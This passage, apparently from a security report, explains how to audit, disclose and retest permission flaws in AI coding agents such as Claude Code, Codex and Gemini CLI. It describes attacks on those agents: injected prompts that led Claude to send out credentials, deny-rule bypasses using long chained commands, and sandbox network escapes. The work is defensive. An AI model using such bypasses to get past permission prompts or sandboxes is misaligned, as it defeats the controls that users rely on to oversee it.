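A white paper by Alex Plaskett of the security firm NCC Group tries to separate intended behaviour from vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Plaskett counts any code that runs before the user trusts a workspace as a vulnerability (Mitchell, 2026, *NCC Group maps security gaps across AI coding agents*). Anthropic has applied the same rule. It accepted three reports of code that ran before Claude Code's trust dialog, and changed the tool to read a project's settings only after the user agrees.

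After the user trusts the workspace, whether a behaviour counts as a vulnerability depends on the control involved. Mitchell lists sandbox escapes, bypassed permission prompts, overwritten sensitive files and unauthorised network access among the threats that remain. Plaskett treats documented modes that skip approval as an accepted risk. He doesn't count a model's refusals as a security boundary, so a vendor can't dismiss a flaw in the harness by arguing that its model usually declines to exploit it.

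For cases after trust, an auditor can ask three practical questions.

1. **Does the documentation promise the boundary?** If it does and the boundary fails, the auditor has found a vulnerability, however unusual the test. Anthropic's sandbox documentation once said that an empty list of permitted sites meant no network access, while the software allowed access to every site. No theory of consent was needed to call that a flaw. The auditor should save a dated copy of the page, because the vendor may rewrite it after the report.
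2. **Would an informed user expect the boundary?** An informed user here is someone who has read the dialog and the main documentation, but not the source code. This question stops vendors from escaping criticism by promising very little. Auditors needn't rely on their own intuition. They can show developers the prompt from GhostApproval, for example, and ask which file will change.
3. **Can the user see the boundary fail?** A visible failure gives the user a chance to stop, while a hidden one leaves them relying on protection they don't have. Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*, describes a flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox that let data inside it go to any server. A user who had set up a list of permitted sites would have had little reason to suspect it.

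The table applies these tests to the disputes above and to the modes that skip approval. Some answers are matters of judgement.

| Case | Assumption in dispute | Promised? | Expected? | Failure visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostApproval in Claude Code | Approving an edit covers wherever the file leads | In part: edits need approval | Yes | No |
| Cato's report on Cursor | Text from a connected tool is not an attacker's | Yes: the sandbox limits writes | Yes | No |
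| TrustFall in Claude Code | Trusting a folder covers starting its tool servers | No | Probably | No |
| Mindgard's reports | Trusting a folder covers later changes | No | Probably | No |
| Armadin's report on Cowork | An attacker already on the host is in scope | No | No | No |
| Modes that skip approval | None: the documentation states the risk | No | No | Yes |

GhostApproval and the flaws Cato reported are vulnerabilities by these tests. TrustFall and Mindgard's findings are harder to classify, because Anthropic has stated a consistent rule about trust and the software follows it. But that rule depends on users understanding a dialog that doesn't explain it. An auditor could fairly report both as failures of informed consent and recommend a clearer dialog, without claiming the agent broke a documented limit. Armadin's report shows that a hidden failure counts as a vulnerability only if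 the user had reason to expect protection.

### When a refusal is sound

Vendors should reject some reports, even when the demonstration is alarming. A researcher who turns off every permission prompt and then shows the agent deleting files has only shown that the tool works as its manual describes. The same is true of Wang's finding about saved approvals. An audit can still include such results as risks of a documented setting.

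Google's refusal to Pillar over Antigravity was different because it disputed only how easily an attacker could exploit the findings. Further evidence about real attacks could change that decision, but it is less likely to persuade a vendor that rejects the premise of a finding. The auditor then has to show that the vendor's position conflicts with its own documentation or with how it treats a similar case, as Adversa AI did by comparing the two warnings.

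An agent can leak credentials even when its permission code has no flaw. Anthropic's post on containment describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine work but told the agent to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. If an outsider reported this, Anthropic could reasonably reply that the user gave the instruction, and that a human contractor would have followed it too.

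That reply would be valid only if the vendor had not said that any part of the product would stop the upload. If the employee had turned on a sandbox described as blocking unknown sites, and the credentials still got out, that would be a vulnerability no matter who typed the prompt.

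## Reporting a flaw, setting a date and checking the fix

An auditor who can show which promise a permission system breaks should tell the vendor privately, in enough detail for its engineers to fix the flaw. The two sides then need to set a publication date, and someone has to check that the fix works.

### Preparing and sending the report

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a researcher should supply the flaw's type, severity and location, the steps to reproduce it, proof such as a script or screen recording, the likely impact and any suggested repair. Each report should cover one flaw. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company's reports of flaws in other organisations' software also list the affected versions and, where feasible, include a ready-made environment for repeating the test.

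For a permission flaw, the evidence package should also include the exact claim the auditor tested, a dated copy of the documentation it came from, the settings files, the control runs and the logs. The auditor should replace any damaging command with a harmless marker program, so that the package is less useful to an attacker if it leaks.

An auditor who finds twenty commands that get past a rule matcher may have found twenty flaws or only one. Under its bounty terms of May 2026, Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and rewards only the first of any duplicate reports. Grouping the commands by underlying cause makes engineers more likely to fix it.

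A second person should reproduce each flaw before the report goes out. OpenAI has a security engineer review every report it sends, including those that another engineer wrote. This check matters more when an AI agent runs the tests, because the agent can produce plausible false findings faster than people can check them. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close theoretical or mistaken reports from AI tools as "Not Applicable".

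The report should go to the vendor's private security contact, not a public issue tracker. Anthropic lists its contact in a standard text file on its website, which links to a form on HackerOne. Anthropic (2026) closed an older disclosure channel to new reports on 7 May and now directs researchers to its public bounty programme. Its contact file still names the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* as the governing policy, so two sets of terms overlap. The policy covers "internet-facing" systems, which is a poor description of a program on a user's own computer. The bounty terms mention Claude Code by name, so they are a better guide to how Anthropic will treat a report about it.

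In those terms, Anthropic announces a wider repair of flaws that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt for commands. It warns that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if that repair will fix the flaws they describe. Users remain exposed until the repair is released, so the auditor should ask when Anthropic expects to release it and test it then. Anthropic also excludes one form of the write-then-trust problem. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking, and other software later runs one of those files, Anthropic holds the user responsible.

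Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, and OpenAI (2025) aims to do the same. An acknowledgement confirms only that the report arrived. The vendor still has to validate the flaw, assess it and decide what to do. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) recommends that order to people who maintain software written in PHP, and tells them that a report is "a head start" and not a breach.

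The two sides should then write a fix plan that states which effect the repair will prevent, which products and versions will receive it, what users can do in the meantime, who will test it and when the details will become public. The first item deserves the most attention, because blocking the one command in the report is much easier than correcting the check that let it through.

### Setting the date

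Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a publication date in advance for the reports it receives. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. OpenAI asks researchers not to disclose the flaw while it works on a fix, and arranges the date afterwards. Taken literally, either policy would let a vendor delay publication indefinitely by never finishing the fix.

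An auditor who publishes without Anthropic's confirmation may lose its safe harbour, since Anthropic alone decides who has followed its policy. The auditor can reduce this risk by proposing a publication date in the first report, where Anthropic asks for any publication plans. The auditor should state the date simply as a plan, because the safe harbour excludes threats and conditional reports.

Organisations that report flaws to others often set firmer dates. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, announced its current rules on 13 November 2026. Anthropic announced its own three days later in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Both are shortening their deadlines because AI has made it faster to find and exploit flaws.

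| Policy | Flaws it covers | When details become public |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, now | Those it reports to vendors | 90 days after the report |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | The same | 60 days after the report |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | The same | 30 days after the report |
| Anthropic, reports before 1 January 2027 | Those it reports to others | 90 days after the report |
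| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | The same | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner |
| OpenAI, outbound | Those it reports to others | No fixed date; usually with the maintainer's consent |
| Anthropic, inbound | Those others report to it | After its written confirmation; no fixed date |
| OpenAI, inbound | Those others report to it | On a date agreed once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place |

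Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Project Zero publishes a flaw's details on the set date whether or not a fix exists. It publishes after seven days if attackers are exploiting the flaw, and earlier if the vendor asks or someone else reveals the details. It has granted five exceptions in twelve years.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows more negotiation. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. For a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, Anthropic aims for seven days and may allow seven more. It generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

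Suppose a vendor fixes a high-severity flaw on day 47. The details come out on day 90 under Project Zero's current rule. Under Anthropic's new rule, the first details come out on day 30, or on day 44 with an extension, both before the fix. The full technical details normally follow on day 77.

Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's view of a flaw's severity, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gains 15 days. Project Zero avoids disputes over severity by using one deadline for every flaw it reports.

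A deadline works only if the finder keeps to it. Anthropic acknowledged in November that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day limit without publication. It is giving the affected maintainers another 30 days before it publishes those reports. Other reports still open on 1 January keep their old deadlines.

Anthropic's 30- and 45-day limits don't apply when someone reports a flaw in Claude Code to Anthropic, but an auditor can still propose them. Anthropic gives volunteer maintainers 30 days to deal with a serious flaw, so it would find it hard to argue that 30 days, with the same extensions, is unreasonable for its own engineers.

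### Silent vendors and shared flaws

If a vendor doesn't reply, the auditor should try a second contact and then a vulnerability coordinator, an organisation that passes reports between finders and vendors. Anthropic will aim to do this after 15 days of silence, instead of the current 30, without moving the publication date. OpenAI may take a report to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, or to a computer emergency response team, which many countries run for this purpose. A coordinator can find the right person at a silent company but is less likely to persuade a vendor that has read and rejected the report.

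When several products share a flaw, the auditor should report it to every vendor on the same day and propose one publication date. Anthropic asks for a separate report to each affected organisation and promises never to restrict reports about other companies' products. The auditor can tell each vendor how many others are affected, and introduce their engineers to one another if the vendors agree.

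When a flaw affects several vendors, they rarely all fix it at the same time. In September 2026 AIR, the startup that later reported the flaw in Vercel's sandbox, published a flaw in four coding agents. The agents requested a reviewed version of an add-on but didn't check that they had received it (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). Anthropic had fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not fixed GitHub Copilot, and Google declined to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. Delaying publication further might have helped Copilot's users, but not Gemini CLI's, who needed to know that no fix was coming. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a similar situation that month, with eight flaws in seven agents and four still unpatched at publication.

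When several vendors share a flaw, the first to release a fix can expose the others, because anyone can compare the old and new versions and look for the same mistake in other products. The auditor should alert the remaining vendors that day and ask whether they can release their fixes early. In its advisory, the first vendor can tell users to update but leave out the class of error until the shared disclosure date. A vendor that doesn't respond shouldn't delay that date.

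OpenAI proposed a fuller procedure in October 2026 for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, assess its impact, and build and test a fix. They also use leading AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Selected organisations get advance notice, so that a hosting company can test a mitigation or a distributor can adapt the fix to an older release.
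3. The responders involve governments.
4. Once the plans for the fix and its disclosure are settled, maintainers inform more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

Maintainers decide which organisations to tell about a flaw before the public, based on whether each one protects others, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep the information safe. They give each organisation only the information its work requires. The group reconsiders its timetable if the flaw leaks, attackers use it, a public patch reveals it or slow repairs increase the danger to users.

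The plan came out of a two-month response to critical flaws in PHP. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, PHP's maintainers led the fixes, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, reports that the companies tried to keep the flaws secret until patches were ready, but that the process broke down at the last moment. OpenAI is still asking for advice on how to weigh giving early notice widely against the risk of a leak.

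Most permission flaws affect one product and don't require involving governments or hosting companies. The plan would suit a flaw in a parsing library that many agents use. But its first stage is useful for any flaw, because a model can try hundreds of variations on a patched command in an afternoon.

### The advisory and the order of publication

The vendor normally publishes an advisory and a CVE number with the fix. OpenAI can assign CVE numbers for its own products and often reserves one once it has confirmed a flaw and begun work on it. It generally assigns them for exploitable flaws in software it distributes, but not for server-side issues, and it excludes misconfigurations. A flaw in the Codex client could therefore get a number while an equally harmful one on OpenAI's servers does not. The auditor should publish a dated notice with its own reference whether or not the vendor assigns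 a number.

Information about a flaw can come out in stages. The examples below describe an invented flaw in an invented agent.

| Information | When to publish it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Soon after the report | "We reported a flaw in ExampleAgent on 1 March." |
| Mitigation | As soon as it works, unless it would point attackers to the flaw | "Use a separate virtual machine for unattended runs." |
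| Affected versions | With the fix, or at the deadline | "Versions 4.0 to 4.3. Update to 4.4." |
| Error class | With the fix, or on the common date if other vendors are still exposed | "An incomplete path check can let the agent read a denied file." |
| Technical detail | After users have had time to update, or at the deadline | The faulty comparison, the correction and a harmless test |

Project Zero names the vendor, the product and the report date soon after it files a report. The public can then see when the disclosure period began, but these details can also show attackers where to look, especially in a small program. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". An auditor who announces a flaw in a named agent should therefore not reveal which part is affected, such as the matching of deny rules.

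If attackers are already using the flaw, warning users takes priority, and the affected versions and a mitigation should be published at once. If the deadline passes without a fix, the notice should include the vendor's response so that users can decide whether to keep using the product.

### Why fixes to AI tools are hard to confirm

Many agents update automatically, which can get a fix to most users quickly. Build servers and companies that pin a version may keep the flaw for months, so an advisory has to include version numbers even when the vendor thinks everyone has updated. An update can also replace the auditor's only vulnerable copy, leaving no way to show that the original test still works.

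When a vendor changes an automatic approver on its servers, users have no version number to check. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that Project Zero has often had to contact vendors several times to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, and that this is particularly hard when vendors neither ship the code to users nor publish it. The team still tracks fixes, but its publication dates no longer depend on them. An auditor should ask for the date and time of any server-side change and record test results from before and after it.

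A flaw can seem to disappear when a new model ignores a planted instruction that the old model followed. The attack may work again with the next model or a differently worded instruction, so the auditor should also retest with prepared proposals.

In August 2026, the security company Novee presented findings at the Black Hat conference that show how much repairs can differ. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Novee tested coding agents in their makers' own GitHub repositories, where the agents ran automatically with their default settings. One hostile message in a project's public issue tracker could start an attack.

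In Claude Code, such a message could let an attacker run code and steal credentials. Anthropic released several patches during the disclosure process, before it assigned CVE-2026-54316. This suggests that the early patches left part of the problem open, although Anthropic may have been fixing separate faults one at a time. Either way, an auditor who stopped after the first patch could have declared the problem solved too soon.

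Novee got around Gemini CLI's limits on shell commands and its isolation, and could steal credentials there too. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and changed how the program decides what to trust in unattended runs. The change would stop some existing set-ups from working until their owners adjusted them. It probably deals with the cause better than blocking another command would, but some owners may restore the old behaviour to get their builds running again. A retest should include the settings that people are likely to use after the update.

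In Codex, a file of standing instructions could carry an attacker's text from one stage of an automated job to the next. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input. That protects the repository, but Novee warned that customers with similar multi-stage jobs might still be vulnerable. A retest of OpenAI's repository alone would not show whether they are.

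### Retesting

The auditor should ask for a test build before release, since a faulty public patch can show attackers where to look while leaving users exposed. The version that users receive needs testing as well, because it may differ from the test build. A retest can follow these steps:

1. Restore the saved machine with the vulnerable version and repeat the original test. If the forbidden effect no longer occurs, something outside the client has changed, perhaps the model or a server, and a pass on the new version won't show that the patch worked.
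2. Install the fixed version, change nothing else and run the same test.
3. Try other cases with the same cause, using different tools, operating systems and permission modes. Claude Code's two symbolic-link gaps show why.
4. Send the prepared proposals directly to the harness.
5. Update an old installation as a user would, keeping its saved approvals and trusted folders. A fix may apply only to approvals given after the update.
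6. Run ordinary tasks. If the fix blocks too many of them, users may stay on the old version or loosen their settings.
7. Repeat the tests after the next few releases and after any server-side change the vendor announces. The vendor should add the harmless cases to its own automated tests.

Step 2 needs enough repetitions when the result depends on a model. If an attack succeeded with probability *p* before the fix, and the fix changed nothing, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops below 5% after 14 failures for an attack that used to work one time in five, and after 59 for one that worked one time in twenty. This many failures shows that the attack has become less likely to succeed, but the auditor still needs the earlier formula to estimate how often it might work now.

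The final report should describe each flaw as fixed, partly fixed, mitigated, unfixed or impossible to verify from outside. A flaw is "mitigated" when the vendor has switched off the vulnerable feature or told users to change a setting. The report should state which version the auditor retested and when, because "the vendor has fixed this" may mean only that the vendor told the auditor it had.

### A checklist for reading an audit report

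A reader can check much of an audit's quality without repeating the tests. If the report omits the version number or doesn't state clearly which effect was forbidden, almost any result is unusable. Other gaps matter most when the report is favourable.

| Question | What a good report contains |
|---|---|
| What did the auditor test? | A precise claim, with the attacker, starting state, settings and forbidden effect |
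| Which product was it? | Client version, model name, operating system and test dates |
| What could the auditor see? | The access level, including any material the vendor refused to provide |
| Who paid, and who could edit the report? | Funding, other ties to the vendor, contract limits and any removals |
| Did the auditor observe the effect? | Evidence from the disk, processes or network, not only the agent's account |
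| Could something else explain a pass? | Control runs, and a way to tell a model's refusal from a harness's block |
| How large was the test? | The number of independent cases, repetitions and failures, with an interval for any rate |
| Did the auditor measure needless blocks? | Results on harmless actions as well as dangerous ones |
| Did the tests adapt? | Attacks that the auditor revised after seeing earlier results |
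| What did the auditor leave out? | Untested tools, modes and platforms |
| Does the vendor agree? | The vendor's reply, and the documentation in force when the auditor ran the test |
| Did anyone check the fix? | A retest by someone other than the developers, including related cases |
| Can others repeat the work? | Harmless test files now, or a date for their release if the flaw is still under embargo |

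## Open, closed or selectively shared permission code

Auditors can retest a fix faster when they can read the corrected code, but if the code is public, attackers can also read it to look for flaws the fix missed. Whether a vendor should publish its permission code depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from it. The best measure is the share of flaws that the vendor and friendly researchers find before attackers do.

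### The case for open design

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key, which users can easily change. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied this idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), calling it "open design". They argued that many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it, that sceptical users can check it for themselves, and that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

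Their last point applies well to coding agents, because the vendor installs the client on every customer's machine, including any attacker's. A rule matcher has no key to keep secret, so it should block a denied command even if the attacker has read both the user's rules and the matcher's code.

Kerckhoffs's principle is that designers should not rely on secrecy. It doesn't follow that publishing a flawed program makes it safer. A vendor could design its permission system to withstand publication and still keep the code private as an extra obstacle to attackers.

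### Anderson's model

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that openness can help attackers and defenders equally. In slightly simplified notation, suppose that an hour spent searching open code finds flaw *i* at rate θᵢ, and that developers fix every flaw that testers find. After *t* hours of testing, flaw *i* remains with probability e^(−θᵢ*t*). If the program has many flaws and they vary widely in difficulty, an attacker finds a remaining one at a rate of

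Σ θᵢ e^(−θᵢ*t*) ≈ *K*/*t*,

where *K* is roughly constant. Closing the code makes every search λ times slower, so the attacker's rate becomes

Σ (θᵢ/λ) e^(−θᵢ*t*/λ) ≈ (1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*.

The λ cancels out. Attackers search more slowly, but testers have also left more flaws for them to find.

This result assumes that secrecy slows testers and attackers by the same factor, that the amount of testing stays the same, and that fixes arrive immediately. Anderson presented it as an ideal case to help people see where real systems differ.

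Permission code differs at once, because the vendor's staff can always read the source. The model is easy to extend to this case. Suppose staff test for *s* hours and friendly outsiders for *o* hours. With closed code, the attacker's rate is *K*/(λ*s* + *o*). With open code it is *K*/(*s* + *o*′), where *o*′ is the time that friendly outsiders spend after publication. Publishing therefore reduces the attacker's rate only if

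*o*′ − *o* > (λ − 1)*s*.

If staff have tested for 1,000 hours and access to the source code makes searching for flaws three times faster, publication has to attract more than 2,000 extra hours of friendly testing. If it makes searching only 1.2 times faster, 200 extra hours are enough. The case for openness therefore depends largely on how much the source code speeds up a search and how many friendly people will read it.

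### Swire's two questions

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire sorted disclosures into four categories by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. One category covers information that helps neither side much, and the other three fit different parts of a permission system.

| Part | Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Swire's category |
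|---|---|---|---|
| Rule matcher and sandbox profile in the client | Low: they already have the program | High: outsiders can find and explain errors | Open source |
| Instructions for an approver on the vendor's servers | High: they can shape requests to pass | High: auditors can explain its mistakes | Information sharing |
| Incident records with unfixed flaws | High | Low, outside the vendor | Military |

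Swire also explained that a hidden defence works best when attackers can try it only a few times, learn little from each attempt, don't share what they learn, and face a defender who can change it between attempts. A rule matcher on the attacker's own computer meets almost none of these conditions. The attacker can test it thousands of times unnoticed, and only the vendor's updates interrupt the learning. An approver on a server is easier to protect, because the vendor can watch for repeated attempts and change its instructions overnight.

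### The leak of 31 March 2026

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, from which anyone could recover about 512,000 lines of the original source. According to VentureBeat, the researcher Chaofan Shou publicised the discovery that morning, and copies spread across GitHub within hours. In a statement to Fortune, Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). An early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

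The leak exposed the complete permission model, including 23 checks that the program ran in sequence on every shell command, and 44 switches for unreleased features. It also exposed the developers' comments, some of which warned that attackers had been able to exploit a certain pattern. The model weights and training data stayed private. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SecurityWeek (*Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak*, 2026) that the leak was "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation" but gave meaningful insight into how the tool enforces permissions.

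VentureBeat's article acknowledges that people could already extract the text strings in the shipped program, and that the leak mainly made research easier. This seems more accurate than the article's opening claim that every enterprise running coding agents has lost a layer of defence. In Anderson's terms, λ fell to 1 for everyone at once, but only for one version of one product.

### Adversa's deny-rule finding

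Two days later, on 2 April, Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) described a flaw in the deny rules. When a command joined more than a fixed number of smaller ones, Claude Code stopped checking the parts and showed a general approval prompt. If the user accepted, a program they had forbidden could run. Adversa AI says it found the flaw within hours of the leak, with help from its own AI research agent.

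The failure was only partly silent, although Adversa AI calls it silent. In Adversa AI's own test, the user could see from the prompt that the command had too many parts to check individually, but not that a deny rule applied. People who accept nearly every prompt would probably have accepted this one. Adversa AI warns that the harness may approve such a request automatically in unattended runs. SecurityWeek adds that Claude refused some of the obviously malicious commands in Adversa AI's tests, which reduces the risk without fixing the deny rule.

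Anthropic's engineers had introduced the limit deliberately. According to Adversa AI, an internal ticket recorded that checking every part of a long command froze the interface, and a comment in the code called the prompt a "safe default". The engineers had also written a newer parser that checked the deny rules before applying the limit, but Anthropic had not enabled it in public versions. This shows that someone at Anthropic had written the correct order of checks, but not that anyone had recognised the old order as a vulnerability. The engineers may have assumed that a prompt was safe enough, without considering users who had asked for a block.

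The date of the fix is uncertain. Adversa AI added on 4 April that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the flaw in version 2.1.90, and quoted a phrase from the release notes. But Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates that version to 1 April, the day before Adversa AI published, and the phrase comes from a line about PowerShell, a different shell from the one in Adversa AI's report. The entries for 9 and 17 April list related repairs to Bash deny rules, including one for joined commands that had received a prompt when they should have been blocked, but none mentions the limit on the number of parts. Anyone with copies of that month's versions could find the date by testing each one with a long command that ends in a harmless marker program.

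### Was the leaked source necessary?

An auditor probably did not need the source code to find the flaw. It was visible in the behaviour of the installed tool, and the approval prompt included an explanation of what had happened. Trying very long commands against a deny rule, a routine test for any parser, would have revealed it.

Outsiders had also been finding similar flaws in the closed client for months. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) credits Nvidia's AI Red Team with reporting a command that got past the approval prompt. GitLab (2026) lists a deny-rule flaw involving symbolic links, rated 7.5 and fixed in version 2.1.7. RyotaK, an engineer at the Japanese firm GMO Flatt Security, started looking after Claude Code unexpectedly ran a command without asking. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) appeared eleven weeks before the leak. It describes eight ways to run commands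 without approval and quotes the patterns that the client used to recognise safe commands. Anthropic responded by replacing its list of dangerous options with a list of permitted ones.

There were even public hints of this flaw. Anthropic had announced in version 2.1.72 that some deny rules had not applied to all forms of a command, and in 2.1.73 that it had fixed freezes caused by permission prompts for complex commands. A week before the leak, Rowan (2026) reported in *The Receipt Was Lying* that a deny rule could miss a forbidden command later in a chain of commands. According to the post, Anthropic closed the report and replied that deny rules are "not designed as a security barrier against adversarial command construction". The post is from a personal blog and is written partly in the voice of an AI agent, so it is weak evidence about the code. But the quoted reply is consistent with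 Anthropic's documentation, which recommends the sandbox for hard limits.

The leaked source let Adversa AI locate the limit directly instead of guessing that one existed. Adversa AI could also see the ticket, the comment and the unused parser, so it could explain the cause and suggest a small repair. Source access gives any auditor this advantage, and here it may have saved days or weeks. We can't tell from this case how long the flaw would have survived without the leak.

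Thousands of people looked at the leaked code because it was a famous company's secret, not just because it was available. An ordinary release of the same code might have attracted far fewer reviewers, and interest would have faded as the novelty wore off. The leak shows how quickly a flaw can surface under intense public interest, but few open projects ever attract that much.

### Malware and takedowns

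The clearest harm from the leak was malware disguised as the leaked source, which didn't require a flaw in Claude Code. Criminals were offering it within 24 hours, according to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*. Victims who searched for the code found convincing GitHub pages and downloaded a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and relayed other people's traffic through their computers. Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related keywords that were created within a week of the leak, and confirmed that two of them distributed malware.

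The criminals had been running the same scheme since at least February under the names of more than 25 other products, so the leak only gave them a new lure. Trend Micro remarks that they didn't need the source code: "They needed the hype." An official release would have reduced this danger, because people who wanted the code could have got it from a genuine source.

Anthropic's attempt to remove the copies also affected bystanders. Its copyright notice named one repository and its copies, but GitHub treated them as part of a larger network that included Anthropic's own public repository. More than 8,000 copies and adaptations briefly disappeared, VentureBeat reports, before Anthropic withdrew the notice for everything except the repository it had named. By then, programmers had already rewritten the tool in other languages, which shows how difficult it is to reverse publication, even when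 it was accidental and the owner has a legal right to have the copies removed.

None of these accounts reports an attack that used the deny-rule flaw. That is mildly reassuring, but a user who clicked "yes" might never have known they had been attacked.

### Open code with serious flaws

Publishing an agent's source code is not enough to make its permission system sound. The surveys of shell rules described earlier found weak permission systems in open agents in many cases. Anyone could already read the source code of OpenCode and Goose when Adversa's GuardFall survey got nearly every test command past their matchers. Gemini CLI is also open, and it had the flaw that Google rated 10.0.

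Anthropic offers a more direct comparison, because it maintains an open component alongside its closed client. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* describes a flaw in the network sandbox, whose code Anthropic publishes. The code that checked a site's name and the code that made the connection could interpret the same name differently, so the agent could reach a forbidden server. Researchers said the flaw had existed since the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025. Anthropic fixed it on 27 March 2026, more than five months later, and said it had found the flaw before the researchers reported it.

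This case also shows a risk of open development. The fix appeared in the public repository on 27 March, but customers did not receive it until four days later, in version 2.1.88, which coincidentally also leaked the rest of the source. In the meantime, anyone who followed the repository could compare the old and new code and work out the flaw. A vendor can reduce this risk by preparing security fixes in a private branch and publishing them at the same time as the release.

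Anthropic's GitHub workflow for Claude Code also had a flaw, even though its code was publicly readable. In June, *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explained that the flaw could have let an attacker take over any repository that used the workflow, including Anthropic's own. Attackers had exploited variants of the misconfigurations described in the article before it appeared, so openness had not kept defenders ahead of attackers on those variants.

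Making code public doesn't guarantee that anyone will review it. Reading a permission system properly takes days, and most users download an open agent to write software. The developers also have to act on what reviewers find. Continue had the best matcher in the GuardFall survey, but its maintainers later archived the project, so a flaw found now may never be fixed.

Closed code is also less hidden than the term suggests. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), the NCC Group paper on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, links to Codex's sandbox source. Claude Code and Cursor are closed, so Plaskett had to obtain their settings from the software itself. The appendix reproduces Claude Code's macOS sandbox profile and the settings from which Cursor builds its own. Plaskett also observes that a flaw in one agent often appears in another because their designs are similar. An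 attacker can therefore study an open agent to learn what to try against a closed one, which exposes the closed vendor to some of the risks of openness with few of the benefits.

### Why counting flaws settles nothing

The number of publicly known flaws in a product depends on how many exist, how hard people looked, whether the vendor published what they found, and how it grouped the results, so comparing these counts between open and closed products can mislead. OpenClaw accounted for about two thirds of the advisories in Li's survey of shell-approval flaws. That may be because its permission system is poor, or because many researchers examined it and its advisory policy is unusually transparent.

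The way vulnerabilities are grouped can change a count severalfold. RyotaK's eight methods share one CVE number, so they add either one or eight to Claude Code's total. Some repairs add nothing to a count of CVEs. Anthropic's release notes for 9 April list six corrections to checks on shell commands that had been too lenient, and none of the entries gives a CVE number, although one of the flaws could have let an attacker run arbitrary code. These repairs came nine days after the leak, but similar entries appear in the notes from before it, so the timing doesn't show that the leak prompted them.

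A count of flaws also leaves out who found each one first, which matters most. If defenders were the first to find 99 of a product's 100 known flaws, its users are better off than those of a product with ten known flaws, five of which attackers found first. Attackers rarely announce their discoveries, so counts of the flaws they found first are too low.

A planted-flaw experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could insert the same harmless permission flaws into two versions of an agent, assign a group of testers to each, give only one group the source code, and record how many flaws each group finds in 100 hours. This would directly estimate λ. Someone would still have to publish real code to learn how many friendly reviewers publication attracts.

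### What AI changes

AI has made both sides of this argument more urgent. Open code gives an attacker's model everything it needs, including the developers' comments and tests, and the model can keep working through tedious code such as a parser. Adversa AI says that AI agents can analyse 500,000 lines of code in minutes. Trend Micro lists the discovery of vulnerabilities among the longer-term risks of the leaked source. In 2020, a vendor that published code could expect a few dozen skilled people to read it, but now anyone with a subscription can have a model read all of it after every update.

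AI also weakens secrecy, since a model can help reconstruct a program that the vendor made hard to read. Adversa AI's example doesn't prove its conclusion that obscurity no longer exists when agents can read so quickly, because the agent was working on leaked source. Praetorian's finding is better evidence because its engineer used Claude Code to help tidy the shipped client, though that client was still JavaScript, which people can read once it is unscrambled. Anthropic already offered native builds of Claude Code, and on 17 April it changed the command-line tool to start a native program instead of bundled JavaScript. Native programs are compiled, which generally makes them harder to interpret. Models can help with those too, but these cases don't show how much longer a model takes to find a permission flaw in compiled code.

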